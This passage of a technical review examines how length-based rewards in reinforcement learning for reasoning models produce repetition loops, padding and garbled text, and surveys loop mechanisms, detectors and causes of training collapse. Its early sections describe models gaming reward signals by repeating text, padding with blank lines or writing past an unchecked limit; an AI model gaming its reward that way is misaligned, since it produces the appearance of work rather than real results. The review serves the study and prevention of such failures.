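Training can produce this repetition without any plan by the model, just by reinforcing whichever sampled responses happened to score higher. The result can look deliberate because the repetition appears where it raises the reward most and has to end before the penalty.

Yeo and colleagues also noticed that the reward pushed length up harder when training accuracy was low, which led to more repetition. Their settings explain why. Suppose the model has a probability *p* of answering a question correctly, and extra text doesn't change it. Writing *c* for the cosine term, which falls from 1 to −1 as the response grows, the expected reward below the limit is

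$$E = p(1.5+0.5c)+(1-p)(-5-5c) = (6.5p-5)+(5.5p-5)c$$

When *p* is below 10/11, or about 91%, the number multiplying *c* is negative, so longer responses have a higher expected reward even though the extra text is useless. The gain is much larger on hard questions. Going from 2,000 to 12,000 tokens raises the expected reward by 7.9 points when the chance of success is 10%, but by only 1.1 points when it is 80%.

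When Yeo and colleagues made the reward for correct answers rise with length, from 0 to 10, responses grew very rapidly and the model became worse at finishing within the limit. In two other runs with identical penalties for wrong answers, responses were longer when the reward for a correct answer was 5 to 6 than when it was 9 to 10.

The researchers interpret this difference as a kind of risk aversion. In their view, when correct answers earn a smaller reward, the model must be more confident in an answer before it is worth giving. The calculation above does not explain the difference, because the 91% threshold is the same in both runs. Another possible explanation is that training code often rescales advantages, so a wider gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers would give length less weight.

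### Penalizing the repeated tokens

To stop the repetition, Yeo and colleagues added an n-gram penalty. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive tokens, and they set *n* to 40. A program moves through the response one token at a time and checks whether the current 40-token run has appeared before. If it has, every token in the repeated run gets a reward of −0.05, but the first copy is not penalized. A loop with a counter that changes at least once every 40 tokens would escape the penalty, because no 40-token run would exactly match an earlier one.

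The paper compares two runs of the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Both used the cosine reward and 16 responses per question, but only one used the repetition penalty. The penalty made responses shorter and improved benchmark performance. The paper shows the results in graphs and gives no numbers for the size of the improvement.

In the conference version, the penalty had no overall benefit for Qwen-2.5-32B. After 80 steps, the average score was 46.8% with the penalty and 46.9% without it. Since the exploit appeared in Llama only after a lot of training, 80 steps may have been too few for the larger model to develop it.

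Yeo and colleagues report that penalizing the repeated tokens worked better than giving the whole response one penalty. A single penalty counts against everything in the response, including any sound reasoning before the loop, so it gives less specific information about what went wrong.

Penalizing repeated tokens also affects the tokens before them, because the researchers used PPO, where a token's advantage depends on later rewards. They therefore gave the repetition penalty its own discount factor, γ, so that a penalty *k* tokens later is multiplied by γ to the power *k*. With γ at 1, a 1,000-token loop counts as −50 against every token before it. With γ at 0.99, the effect halves about every 69 tokens, so reasoning 500 tokens before the loop is almost unaffected.

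A separate set of Llama runs tested different values. All the trained models in this table were trained with the cosine reward and the repetition penalty, and without a discount on the correctness reward.

| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Repetition factor 1 (no discount) | Repetition factor 0.999 | Repetition factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 50.4% | 55.7% | 58.0% | 57.8% |
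| AIME 2024 | 3.5% | 5.0% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| TheoremQA | 20.6% | 25.7% | 26.0% | 24.5% |
| MMLU-Pro-1k | 32.4% | 34.5% | 36.5% | 33.3% |

These results modestly support a local penalty. A discount factor of 0.999 beat no discount on three of the four benchmarks, but 0.99 did so only on MATH-500. Discounting the reward for correctness did more harm. When the penalty and the correctness reward both had a factor of 0.99, the MATH-500 score fell to 47.9%, below the score before training. Steps far from the final answer then got little credit, and the model abandoned approaches too quickly.

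A penalty can also fail to deter long loops if it discounts later repetition too heavily. With γ at 0.99, the penalty that counts against the start of a loop can never exceed 0.05/(1 − 0.99), or 5 points, however long the loop runs. On a question that the model cannot solve, stretching a response from 2,000 to 12,000 tokens gains 8.9 points, so a long loop would still produce a net gain. With γ at 0.999, the maximum penalty is 50 points, and the loop would not produce a net gain. This might be why Yeo and colleagues needed a stronger penalty when accuracy was low, although they did not test this explanation.

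### Paying for length directly

Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, tried a simpler bonus on a model already fine-tuned for reasoning:

$$R = \frac{L}{L_{\max}} \pm 1$$

The model gets +1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus the fraction of the token limit it used. Correct answers always score higher than wrong ones, but a longer response earns more in either case.

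They also tried two ways of choosing training examples to encourage longer responses. One used only questions whose correct responses were longer on average than their wrong ones. The other trained on each question's longest correct response and shortest wrong response, provided the correct one was longer.

All three methods made responses longer and less accurate, and the direct bonus lengthened them most. Fewer responses finished within the token limit, so more questions went unanswered.

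The formula makes this outcome likely because the bonus is largest just below the limit, so the best strategy is to use nearly all the space and then answer. A response that runs slightly too long loses its answer but keeps the length bonus. If the program scores it as wrong, the response gets 1 − 1 = 0, which is still better than the −0.75 for a wrong answer that used a quarter of the space.

A length bonus can also influence training on questions where correctness gives no signal because the responses are all wrong or all correct. In a GRPO group of 16, the longer responses then get positive advantages and the shorter ones get negative advantages. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes these advantages as large as those from a real difference in correctness.

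Chen and colleagues conclude that length results from better performance rather than causing it. Their results support a narrower claim, that rewarding length does not reliably improve reasoning.

Models rewarded for length sometimes pad their output. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) describes a model that added blank lines or several identical reasoning steps when given a length reward. *Gazal-R1* (2025) describes a medical model that artificially repeated phrases under length-based rewards. Its developers added a penalty for repeated three-word sequences.

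A reward that doesn't measure length can still encourage repetition. To preserve the quality of responses, *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tested a bonus for text to which a reference model assigned high probability. Repeated text is easy to predict, so it received a high bonus. Average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the share of two-token sequences that were unique fell from 71% to 18%. The quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

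### Bonuses with a ceiling

Chen and colleagues got better results with a bonus for words associated with checking and reconsidering, such as "wait", "verify" and "alternatively". The bonus stopped growing after 20 uses. Responses became longer, but accuracy did not fall as it had with the other methods. The cap probably helped by limiting how much reward the model could get from the words alone, but the researchers did not test an uncapped version.

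Another reward with a ceiling gave 3 points if the reasoning had at least three lines. A fourth line added nothing to the reward, so the model had little reason to pad further. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checked for padding in the model's responses to 1,319 school-level mathematics problems. Correct responses averaged 6.5 lines and wrong ones 5.5, and a larger share of the lines in correct responses contained arithmetic. This is evidence against simple padding with empty lines, though it does not rule out subtler tricks.

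A length reward does not always cause lasting repetition. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) trained a model with rewards for format and length, without checking whether its answers were correct. Repetition was high at first, mainly because the model kept repeating the command that marks a final answer. Repetition dropped sharply after 15 steps and then remained stable.

Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a released model, with a capped cosine reward. In the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), the score for a wrong answer rises with length, from −1 at zero tokens to −0.5 at 3,702 tokens, then stays there. A correct answer scores the full 1 up to 25,600 tokens. The reward also includes a small penalty, applied once to the whole response, for five-word sequences that occur more than five times.

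Wrong answers still lengthened faster than correct ones during training. The report attributes this to the reward and calls it desirable because the model is learning to think longer when its answer is wrong. But a wrong answer gets no extra reward for length beyond 3,702 tokens, so the length bonus cannot directly explain growth past that point. The training formula also divides each response's loss by its length, which creates the bias that Liu and colleagues identified. That bias has no length limit and may explain some of the later growth.

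The model improved despite the growth. After 90 training steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024 had risen from 74.6% to 81.3%. Further training brought no more gains.

### Ring-Zero's text after the answer

Tang and colleagues found a case where extra text did not increase the reward. They gave their 104-billion-parameter model one point for a correct answer and one for following the required format, and they compared two formats. The looser one required tags around the reasoning but did not specify how the response should end. With this format, responses grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat. The team read the responses and found that the model was giving its answer and then adding endless garbled text.

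The stricter format also required tags around the answer, followed by the end-of-sequence token. A response that did not end this way got no credit. This prevented the runaway growth, and the team used the stricter format in every stage of training.

In Tang and colleagues' case, the reward did not penalize the text after the answer, but that text did not raise the score either. It therefore does not meet Arunkumar's definition of reward hacking, and "exploits" fits poorly in their statement that the model "exploits the loose format". Under the cosine reward, by contrast, repetition raised the score of a failed answer.

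*CoRe* (2026) describes two problems with a model that rewrites video search queries. The model learned to exploit the reward by adding phrases that covered several possible meanings of a query, which raised its score. It also wrote past a fixed length, which carried no penalty because the scoring program ignored any text beyond that point. The developers added a separate penalty for each problem.

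The lack of a penalty let Ring-Zero's model keep writing, but the training update may have caused its responses to keep getting longer. If a response with a correct answer was still rewarded despite its garbled ending, a positive advantage would have made every token more likely, including the garbled ones. A response that never stopped also had no end-of-sequence token to reinforce. If these runs used the token-level loss from the team's first training stage, longer endings would also have had more influence on the update.

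The stricter rule has the opposite effect because a response that never stops scores zero. When other responses in its group end properly and earn credit, its advantage is negative, and training makes its garbled tokens less likely. Training the model on the loose format with a sample-level loss would show how much of the growth came from the loss and how much from the missing stop token.

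## Why do reasoning models fall into repetition loops?

Rewarding length can encourage models to repeat themselves, but they also loop when no reward encourages repetition, and they still loop after training has ended. Researchers know more about why loops continue than about why they start.

### Why a loop lasts

A language model chooses each token based on all the text so far, including its own output. If that text contains a repeated sentence, another copy becomes more likely. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, call this the self-reinforcement effect. They took 3,000 sentences, repeated each one 100 times, fed the results to a model with 750 million parameters and recorded the probability of every token. After one earlier copy, over 90% of the tokens were more probable than the first time. Further copies raised the probabilities until they levelled off. Strings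 of random words also showed the effect, but the probabilities rose faster and higher for ordinary sentences.

Suppose a model has started to repeat a 20-token sentence. To write another full copy, it has to pick the expected token 20 times in a row. If each of those tokens has probability *q*, the chance of another copy is *q*²⁰. The table shows this chance for some invented values of *q*, along with the average number of further copies if *q* stayed the same.

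| Probability of each token | Chance of another full copy | Average number of further copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.2% | 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 0.6 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 4.5 |
| 0.999 | 98% | 50 |
| 0.9999 | 99.8% | 500 |

If each token has a 0.95 probability of continuing the loop, most loops would end before completing another copy. But each copy raises that probability, so a loop that lasts for a few copies becomes more likely to continue. At 0.9999, it would run for about 10,000 tokens on average.

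*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) measured the rise in eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The probabilities climbed steeply over the first few repetitions, and in most models they were still rising slowly after 200.

The settings used to generate text can make it harder for a model to escape a loop. One is the temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens. At temperature 1 the model samples from its own probabilities, and at 0 it always picks the most probable token. Suppose the token that continues the loop has probability 0.99 and one alternative has 0.01. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 raises the 0.99 to about 0.9995. If every token in a 20-token passage has these probabilities, the chance of repeating the whole passage again rises from 82% to 99%.

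Another setting is top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability such as 0.9. Once the loop's next token reaches a probability of 0.9, it is the only token the model can choose. Depending on the model, 71% to 100% of the passages Chen and Wang tested at that threshold became impossible to leave and stayed so through the last ten repetitions, compared with none without top-p.

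Top-p is not the main cause of loops, though. Qwen3-4B, sampled at temperature 0.6 with no such cut-off, still looped until the token limit in 53 of 360 responses to requests for lists, tables and similar text, compared with 59 under its default settings. Removing the cut-off gives the model only a tiny chance of escaping a loop, which makes little difference within a limited number of tokens.

Developers can also lower the scores of tokens that would repeat earlier text. Chen and Wang show that a penalty with a fixed maximum only raises the probability threshold at which a loop becomes inescapable, whereas a penalty that keeps growing with each copy can eventually break the loop. Such penalties also penalize useful repetition. One popular type cut accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks by 2.5 to 14.2 points, because derivations reuse the same expressions.

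### Which models loop, and on which problems?

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined whether loops originate in what models learn during training. They gave nine open reasoning models the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. For each problem, they sampled 20 responses at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-gram at least 20 times.

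All nine models looped at temperature 0, and loops became rarer as the temperature rose.

| Model | Looping responses at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

These rates depend on how a loop is defined. When the team instead counted any 10-gram that appeared ten times, QwQ-32B's rate rose from 4% to 49%. They read responses that only the looser rule flagged, and nearly all were harmless, such as a solution that kept using the same formula.

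Larger models looped less than smaller ones in the same family, and most models looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the 20 hardest problems and 13% of those to the 20 easiest. The Phi-4 models were the exception. They looped more on problems they could solve, because they often found the answer and then endlessly repeated lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text".

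The OpenThinker3 models learned by distillation, which means fine-tuning one model, the student, on responses from another, the teacher. Their teacher, QwQ-32B, looped far less than they did. Pipis and colleagues argue that a student with perfect knowledge of its teacher's behaviour would loop no more than the teacher, so the extra loops must come from errors in learning.

The students are also much smaller than their teacher, so this comparison can't separate the effect of distillation from the effect of size. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is a partial check, because it is as large as QwQ-32B but looped in 37% of its responses. But it learned from a different teacher, DeepSeek-R1, which the study did not test.

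One response from OpenThinker3-1.5B is an example of such an error. The problem asks for a probability involving pairs of letters, each pair in alphabetical order. The model counted the possible pairings correctly, then endlessly repeated that each word is "the two letters in alphabetical order". The researchers cut the response just before the final loop and had both this student model and its teacher continue it. At temperature 0, all five of the student's continuations looped and none of the teacher's did. The researchers also sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7, and GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's contained a useful insight, compared with one of the student's.

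A bad enough context can make the teacher loop too. In another response, the student had repeated the same mistake several times before getting stuck listing sums. When the teacher took over at that point, all five of its continuations at temperature 0 got stuck in the same loop.

### A graph with one hard choice

Pipis and colleagues then built a task in which they knew the correct probability of every move. The model sees a map in which a start point leads to a hub with five separate paths out, one of which ends at the goal. The training examples are walks from the start to the goal that, at every point, move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. The jump back represents restating a fact or starting again in a chain of thought.

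The only hard choice is at the hub, where the model has to work out which of five paths ends at the goal. Everywhere else, only one path leads onward. In the training data, walks move on from the hub with probability 0.7 and jump back with probability 0.3. Jumping back is easy to learn, so the model gives it the full 0.3. If the model can't tell which path leads to the goal, the best it can do is split the 0.7 equally, giving each path 0.14. Jumping back is then its most probable single move, so at temperature 0 it goes from the start to the hub and back repeatedly.

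More generally, if the easy move has probability *p* and the model cannot tell *n* harder moves apart, it loops at temperature 0 whenever

$$p > \frac{1-p}{n}$$

The team trained a model with about 85 million parameters on these walks, and it behaved much as the calculation predicts. At temperature 0 it reached the goal in 5.5% of tests, whereas choosing a path at random would have succeeded in 20%. On a map with shorter paths, the model learned the choice at the hub, and the loops disappeared.

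Sampling at temperature *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the idealized case, the model jumps back from the hub 90% of the time at temperature 0.2, 48% at 0.5 and 30% at 1. A higher temperature therefore gets the model out of the loop, but the right path is still no more likely than any of the wrong ones.

The guessing makes the model's walks longer. In a variant where the training walks sometimes explored wrong paths, the trained model's walks averaged 67.4 tokens at temperature 1, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. The model reached the goal 72% of the time, while a perfect learner almost always would.

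Loops can also arise when every choice is easy. In another experiment, each training walk took one of the five paths at random and started again after a wrong one. The model's probabilities were only slightly off, but they tended to favour the same paths on every visit to the hub. At temperature 0, it kept repeating those paths and reached the goal only 44% of the time. At higher temperatures, its accuracy rose to about 99%, and its walks at temperature 1 were as short as those in the training data. Training on walks that favoured untried paths eliminated the loops, even at temperature 0.

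The graph model did not reinforce its own loops until the researchers changed its training data. They replaced 0.1% of the examples with walks that alternated endlessly between the start and the hub. After this change, the model's probability of jumping back rose towards 1 as a loop continued, whereas before it had stayed roughly constant. A few repetitive documents in pretraining data might cause the same behaviour in a language model.

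### What a higher temperature leaves unsolved

Larger models show a similar pattern. At high temperatures the OpenThinker3 students rarely looped, but their responses were still much longer than their teacher's. Raising the temperature also doesn't stop every loop. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (2026), MiniMax M2.5 looped until the token limit in 27 of 1,500 calls at temperature 0. When the researchers reran those 27 at temperature 1, 25 finished and two still looped on each of three attempts.

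Liquid AI tried to remove the starting points instead. Its paper *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a program that finds the token at which a response begins to repeat itself, then trains the model to prefer up to 20 alternatives at that position. Many loops began at ordinary words, including "The" (11% of loops), "So", "Alternatively" and "Wait". The share of looping responses fell from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of one of the company's models and, at temperature 0, from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B.

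Before this training, the company's model scored better on benchmarks as the temperature rose and loops became rarer. After the training, a temperature of 1 lowered the scores. At least in this model, much of the apparent benefit of a higher temperature had come from avoiding loops. However, training for too long often created new loops.

### Numerical loops and statement loops

Some tasks cause loops far more often than AIME does. *Circular Reasoning* introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 problems chosen to trigger loops. It has 100 problems each on square roots, long division, Newton's method, the Tower of Hanoi, truth-teller puzzles, path planning and logical paradoxes. An instruction requires the model to show every step.

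The researchers distinguish numerical loops, in which a model repeats a pattern of digits, from statement loops, in which it repeats sentences.

| Model | Type | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-base | Base | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Chat | 19.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | Reasoning | 4.4% | 0.3% |

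Numerical loops were about as common in base and chat models as in reasoning models. Even a correct decimal expansion can contain repeated digits if it is long, and once these fill the recent text, the model is more likely to keep repeating them. Statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models. They often began when a model kept trying to solve a problem it could not solve, with sentences that opened with "But" or "Wait". Training a model to reconsider its work gives it more chances to repeat the same reasoning.

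*Circular Reasoning* finds no significant link between looping and either model size or distillation, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different model families. Within the R1-Distill-Qwen family, the total loop rate on LoopBench fell from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 56% at 14 billion and 50% at 32 billion, in line with the AIME results. The case against Pipis and colleagues is stronger on distillation. A version of Qwen3-8B distilled from a later DeepSeek-R1 looped on 15% of the problems, about half the rate of Qwen's own reasoning model of that size. Distillation can therefore produce a fairly stable model, and what the student learns from the examples probably matters more than the method.

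### Warning signs before a loop

The same study looked at hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes internally for each token. During a loop, the hidden states for the same word in successive repetitions of the text became almost identical. A simple classifier distinguished looping text from normal text with over 99% accuracy.

The researchers also grouped sentences by their hidden states and found that the model was cycling through the same few groups before its wording began to repeat. Just before a loop, words such as "But" and "Wait" became more frequent and received more of the model's attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier tokens when the model chooses the next one. Once the loop was under way, attention went mostly to the start of the text and to the most recent tokens, which by then were all repetition.

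To predict statement loops, the researchers gave each sentence a score *x* for how much its hidden state resembled a loop, and kept a running total:

$$S_i = \max(0,\ S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

Here *r* is the average score in normal text, so the total grows only when scores stay above that average. The method raises an alarm if the total remains over a threshold for several sentences. Across eight models, it caught 64% to 76% of loops before the repetition began, typically 1,300 to 1,900 tokens ahead. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses.

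That false-alarm rate is too high for stopping responses automatically. The tests used similar numbers of looping and normal responses, but loops are usually rarer. If 50 of 1,000 responses looped, a detector that caught 74% of them with a 28% false-alarm rate would flag 37 loops and 266 normal responses. The detector would be more useful for triggering a harmless step, such as a closer check.

### Does reinforcement learning cause loops?

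The cleanest comparison suggests that a short run of reinforcement learning barely changes how often a model loops. Microsoft made Phi-4-reasoning-plus by applying such a run to Phi-4-reasoning, which had learned from another model's solutions. The loop rate on AIME was already 43% before the run and was 45% after it. On LoopBench, it went from 41.2% to 41.9%. This comparison is weak evidence about runs of thousands of steps.

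In other cases loops became rarer, but the training did more than reward correct answers. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* (2026) reports a small model's loop rate after each stage of training. Fine-tuning on worked examples barely changed the rate, from 15.7% to 15.0%. The next stage trained the model to prefer better responses over worse ones, always treating a looping response as the worse one, and the rate fell to 4.3%. Reinforcement learning with a penalty on repeated n-grams then lowered it to 0.4%.

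*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the kind of looping can change too. Before reinforcement learning, 57% of Qwen3-8B's responses to AIME 2025 problems counted as looping. The rate was 48% after training with a reward based on grading the whole response against a list of criteria, and 27% when each step was graded separately. Under the whole-response reward, self-correction phrases rose from 0.9 to 25.4 per response. The study's broad definition of looping includes any response with more than 20 such phrases, so repeated self-correction had probably replaced some of the original loops.

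Imitation may be the more important source of loops. *DeLoop* (2026) studied models that carry out tasks step by step and sometimes repeat the same action. Preference training reduced the loop rate to 6.5%, fine-tuning the models to imitate successful examples then raised it to 29.7%, and more preference training cut it to 2.3%.

One likely reason is that the worked examples used in training don't include the model's own loops, so training on them doesn't discourage looping. Reinforcement learning can discourage it, because a looping rollout is usually scored as wrong. But GRPO provides no training signal when every response in a group fails, so loops in that group go unpenalized. Groups are most likely to fail entirely on hard problems, where most models also loop most, so reinforcement learning with a plain correctness reward may discourage looping least where it is most common.

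Training with hints can make repetition worse. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics in several languages. They compared ordinary GRPO with QUESTA, an existing method that adds part of a worked solution to each training question. QUESTA earned higher rewards in training and made responses much longer, but the model did worse on test questions, which came without hints. Its repetition score rose sharply, and they concluded that most of the added length was repetition. They suggest that the model had come to depend on the hints and repeated itself without them.

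The repetition score may have risen partly because the responses got longer, but the drop in test performance suggests that the extra text was not useful reasoning. Fan and colleagues' own method, LANG, gradually withdraws the hints during training.

### Stopping a loop early

During training, a looping rollout wastes computation and adds thousands of repeated tokens to the update. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes a rule that stops generation once 3,000 consecutive tokens have each had a probability above 0.99. The team wanted to catch loops before they grew long instead of penalizing them afterwards, and reports that the rule prevented instability and sped up generation.

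The rule relies on self-reinforcement, which makes near-certain predictions normal in a loop. Normal reasoning regularly reaches points where several next words are plausible, which resets the count. Even if 99% of ordinary tokens were above the threshold, independently of one another, the chance that a given run of 3,000 would all be above it would be less than one in a trillion. If a rollout began to loop at token 5,000 and stayed above the threshold from token 5,500 on, the program would stop it at 8,500 instead of at MiniMax-M1's initial limit of 40,000.

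MiniMax used token probabilities to detect loops because simple text matching missed loops whose wording varied. *Nougat* (2023), a model that converts scanned academic papers into text, sometimes alternated between two sentences while changing a few words, so its developers, too, monitored the model's scores for its most likely tokens instead of looking for exact repeats.

The 3,000-token rule would miss a loop that includes an uncertain token in every cycle, such as an unpredictable number, because that token would keep resetting the count. A model that copies out a very long passage for a good reason could also trigger the rule by mistake.

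Text matching can catch some loops that the probability rule misses. *ShortOPD* (2026) describes a detector that compares each of the last 512 tokens of a response with the token a fixed distance earlier, trying every distance from 1 to 10. It requires high agreement rather than a perfect match, so it can still detect a loop in which one token changes. However, it would miss a 20-token sentence repeated word for word, which the probability rule would eventually catch.

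## Why do some long runs end in garbled text?

A training run can improve for hundreds or thousands of steps and then break down. The reward falls sharply, and responses may become much longer or turn into nonsense. Researchers call this training collapse. It affects most responses because the fault is in the policy, the probabilities the model uses to choose each next token.

If 2 responses in 100 are garbled and new samples for the same questions are fine, the policy still works and has only produced a few bad responses. The policy itself is bad if 90 in 100 are garbled, including answers to questions the model used to get right. Recovery is then difficult, because a group in which every response fails gives GRPO no training signal about correctness.

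Researchers often track collapse through entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H=-\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v)$$

If one token has probability 0.99 and another has 0.01, the entropy is 0.06. If ten tokens are equally likely, it is 2.3. Collapse can push entropy towards zero, so that the model writes almost the same thing every time, or push it up, so that unsuitable tokens become likely and the text turns to nonsense.

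A small rise in entropy is more likely to damage a long response than a short one. If each token has a 0.01% chance of being nonsense, a 1,000-token response has a 90% chance of containing none, but a 40,000-token response has only a 2% chance. A nonsense token also makes it harder for the model to continue sensibly.

### Penalties on late tokens

MiniMax raised M1's limit on response length from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens in five steps. Late in training at each limit, the ends of responses became incoherent or garbled. Perplexity, which is high when the model gives its own text a low probability, rose at the same time. The model can handle a million tokens, so these responses were far below the limit of its architecture.

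*MiniMax-M1* attributes the garbled text to wrong responses, which grew longer much faster than correct ones and often reached the length limit first. As a result, the late parts of the text received mostly penalties.

For example, a group might contain eight correct responses of 10,000 tokens, each with an advantage of +1, and eight wrong ones of 40,000 tokens, each with an advantage of −1. Up to token 10,000, each position has eight rewarded tokens and eight penalized ones. After that, every token is penalized. A token-level loss puts 60% of the group's total weight on these later tokens, compared with 37.5% for a sample-level loss.

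Lowering the probability of one token raises the probability of others, but the penalty doesn't distinguish tokens that make sense from those that don't. Correct responses of the same length would reinforce sensible tokens at the same positions.

MiniMax stopped repetitive responses early, using the rule based on token probabilities. It also combined sample-level loss with token-level normalization and reduced the maximum size of updates, both overall and for individual tokens. The report does not give separate results for each change, so it is unclear which mattered most. The team also used fewer synthetic reasoning problems, because the responses to them often became repetitive and made long training runs unstable.

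In this account, length contributes to the collapse only because the longest responses are mostly wrong. Entropy may instead have risen slightly everywhere, with errors building up towards the end. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could give the model the first 30,000 tokens of a sound solution and measure its entropy on the next token. High entropy would point to damage at late positions, while low entropy would suggest that the garbling started with errors earlier in the response.

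### Collapse without longer responses

Penalties can also ruin a policy while response length stays the same. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train small Qwen2.5 models to answer English questions with a search engine. In one run, the probability of correct responses fell slowly from step 60 to step 120, even though the reward was still rising. The probability then dropped sharply, the updates became very large and the run collapsed. Entropy rose sharply, and the model began writing random tokens. Response length and the share of valid searches barely changed.

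*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) had already named this effect lazy likelihood displacement, in which training makes correct responses less likely or hardly more likely. It can happen because correct and wrong responses share much of their text. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong responses in the search experiment began with a search that found the same documents as a correct response. GRPO penalized those good searches along with the rest of the response.

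Deng and colleagues measured the effect directly by applying a single GRPO update for one question, recording the change in the probability of its correct responses, and resetting the model before the next question. With the model from steps 120 to 140, correct responses became less likely for more than half of the questions.

Without a penalty for lowering the probability of responses with a positive or zero advantage, one run collapsed at around step 200. A weak penalty delayed the collapse to around step 220, and one 20 times stronger prevented it. This is good evidence that the falling probabilities help cause the collapse. Longer responses are an unlikely cause, because response length stayed steady.

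In *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Qi, Mo and colleagues (2026) trained a multilingual version of Search-R1, an existing method for teaching models to search. Its reward collapsed from around step 160, and its responses grew uncontrollably. Their own method, LCRL, stayed stable, and its responses were about 12% shorter in the later stages of training.

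LCRL groups responses to the same question in different languages, gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one, and penalizes wrong answers that resemble each other. Comparing it with the failed run therefore doesn't isolate the effect of length. Still, LCRL trained stably with responses nearly as long as those in the failed run, so length alone probably did not cause the collapse. Retraining the failed method with a lower token limit would test this directly. If it still collapsed near step 160, the longer responses were probably a symptom of the collapse, not its cause.

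### Two programs, two sets of probabilities

Reinforcement learning for language models usually uses one program, built for fast text generation, to write the rollouts and another to compute the updates. Both run the same model, but they perform its calculations in different orders and sometimes at different precision. Because computers round intermediate results, the two programs give the same token slightly different probabilities.

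The sampling and training programs usually compute nearly the same token probabilities, but occasionally the difference changes which token is most likely. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. After "The problem states", the most likely token was "that" in the sampling program, but a colon and a blank line in the training program.

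For the same study, the researchers built VeXact, a sampling program whose probabilities exactly match those used in training. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B once with VeXact and once with vLLM, a widely used sampling program, and kept everything else the same. The vLLM run improved until step 280, then its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534. A mismatch between sampling and training probabilities can therefore cause a collapse by itself.

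Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. A small rounding difference can change which experts process a token. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that rounding explains the many small differences between the training and inference programs, while mismatched expert choices greatly increase the number of large ones.

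A few tokens may be enough to do damage if their probabilities differ greatly between the sampling and training programs. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal model, found that a single such token often made a whole response collapse. The token could have a probability above 0.4 in the sampling program and only 0.01 in the training program, while the probabilities of other tokens differed by about 0.001. Batches with more collapsed responses had higher entropy and larger updates. Strict filtering kept the bad samples out of training, whereas other remedies delayed the rise in entropy by only a few steps.

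Higher precision can reduce the mismatch. When MiniMax computed M1's final layer more precisely, the correlation between the two programs' probabilities rose from about 0.9 to 0.99. Before that change, the reward had not grown.

### Does the mismatch build up with length?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, derive a limit on how much the mismatch can distort an update. If the two programs' next-token probabilities differ by at most Δ, the error for a response of *T* tokens satisfies

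$$\lVert g_{\text{actual}}-g_{\text{ideal}}\rVert \le 2B\Delta T^2$$

where *g* is the update direction and *B* limits the effect of a single token. One factor of *T* comes from adding up the errors at every position. The other comes from the text already written: each earlier disagreement changes which texts the model is likely to have reached, so the difference can grow with position. Tripling the length raises the limit ninefold. The actual error could grow much more slowly, because this is only an upper bound.

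In experiments with Qwen3-4B-Base, average response length jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around step 100. Accuracy collapsed at around step 300, when the measured mismatch also rose. That measure is an imperfect test of the theory because the paper defines it as a sum of log-probabilities, not divided by length, so it can rise simply because responses are longer.

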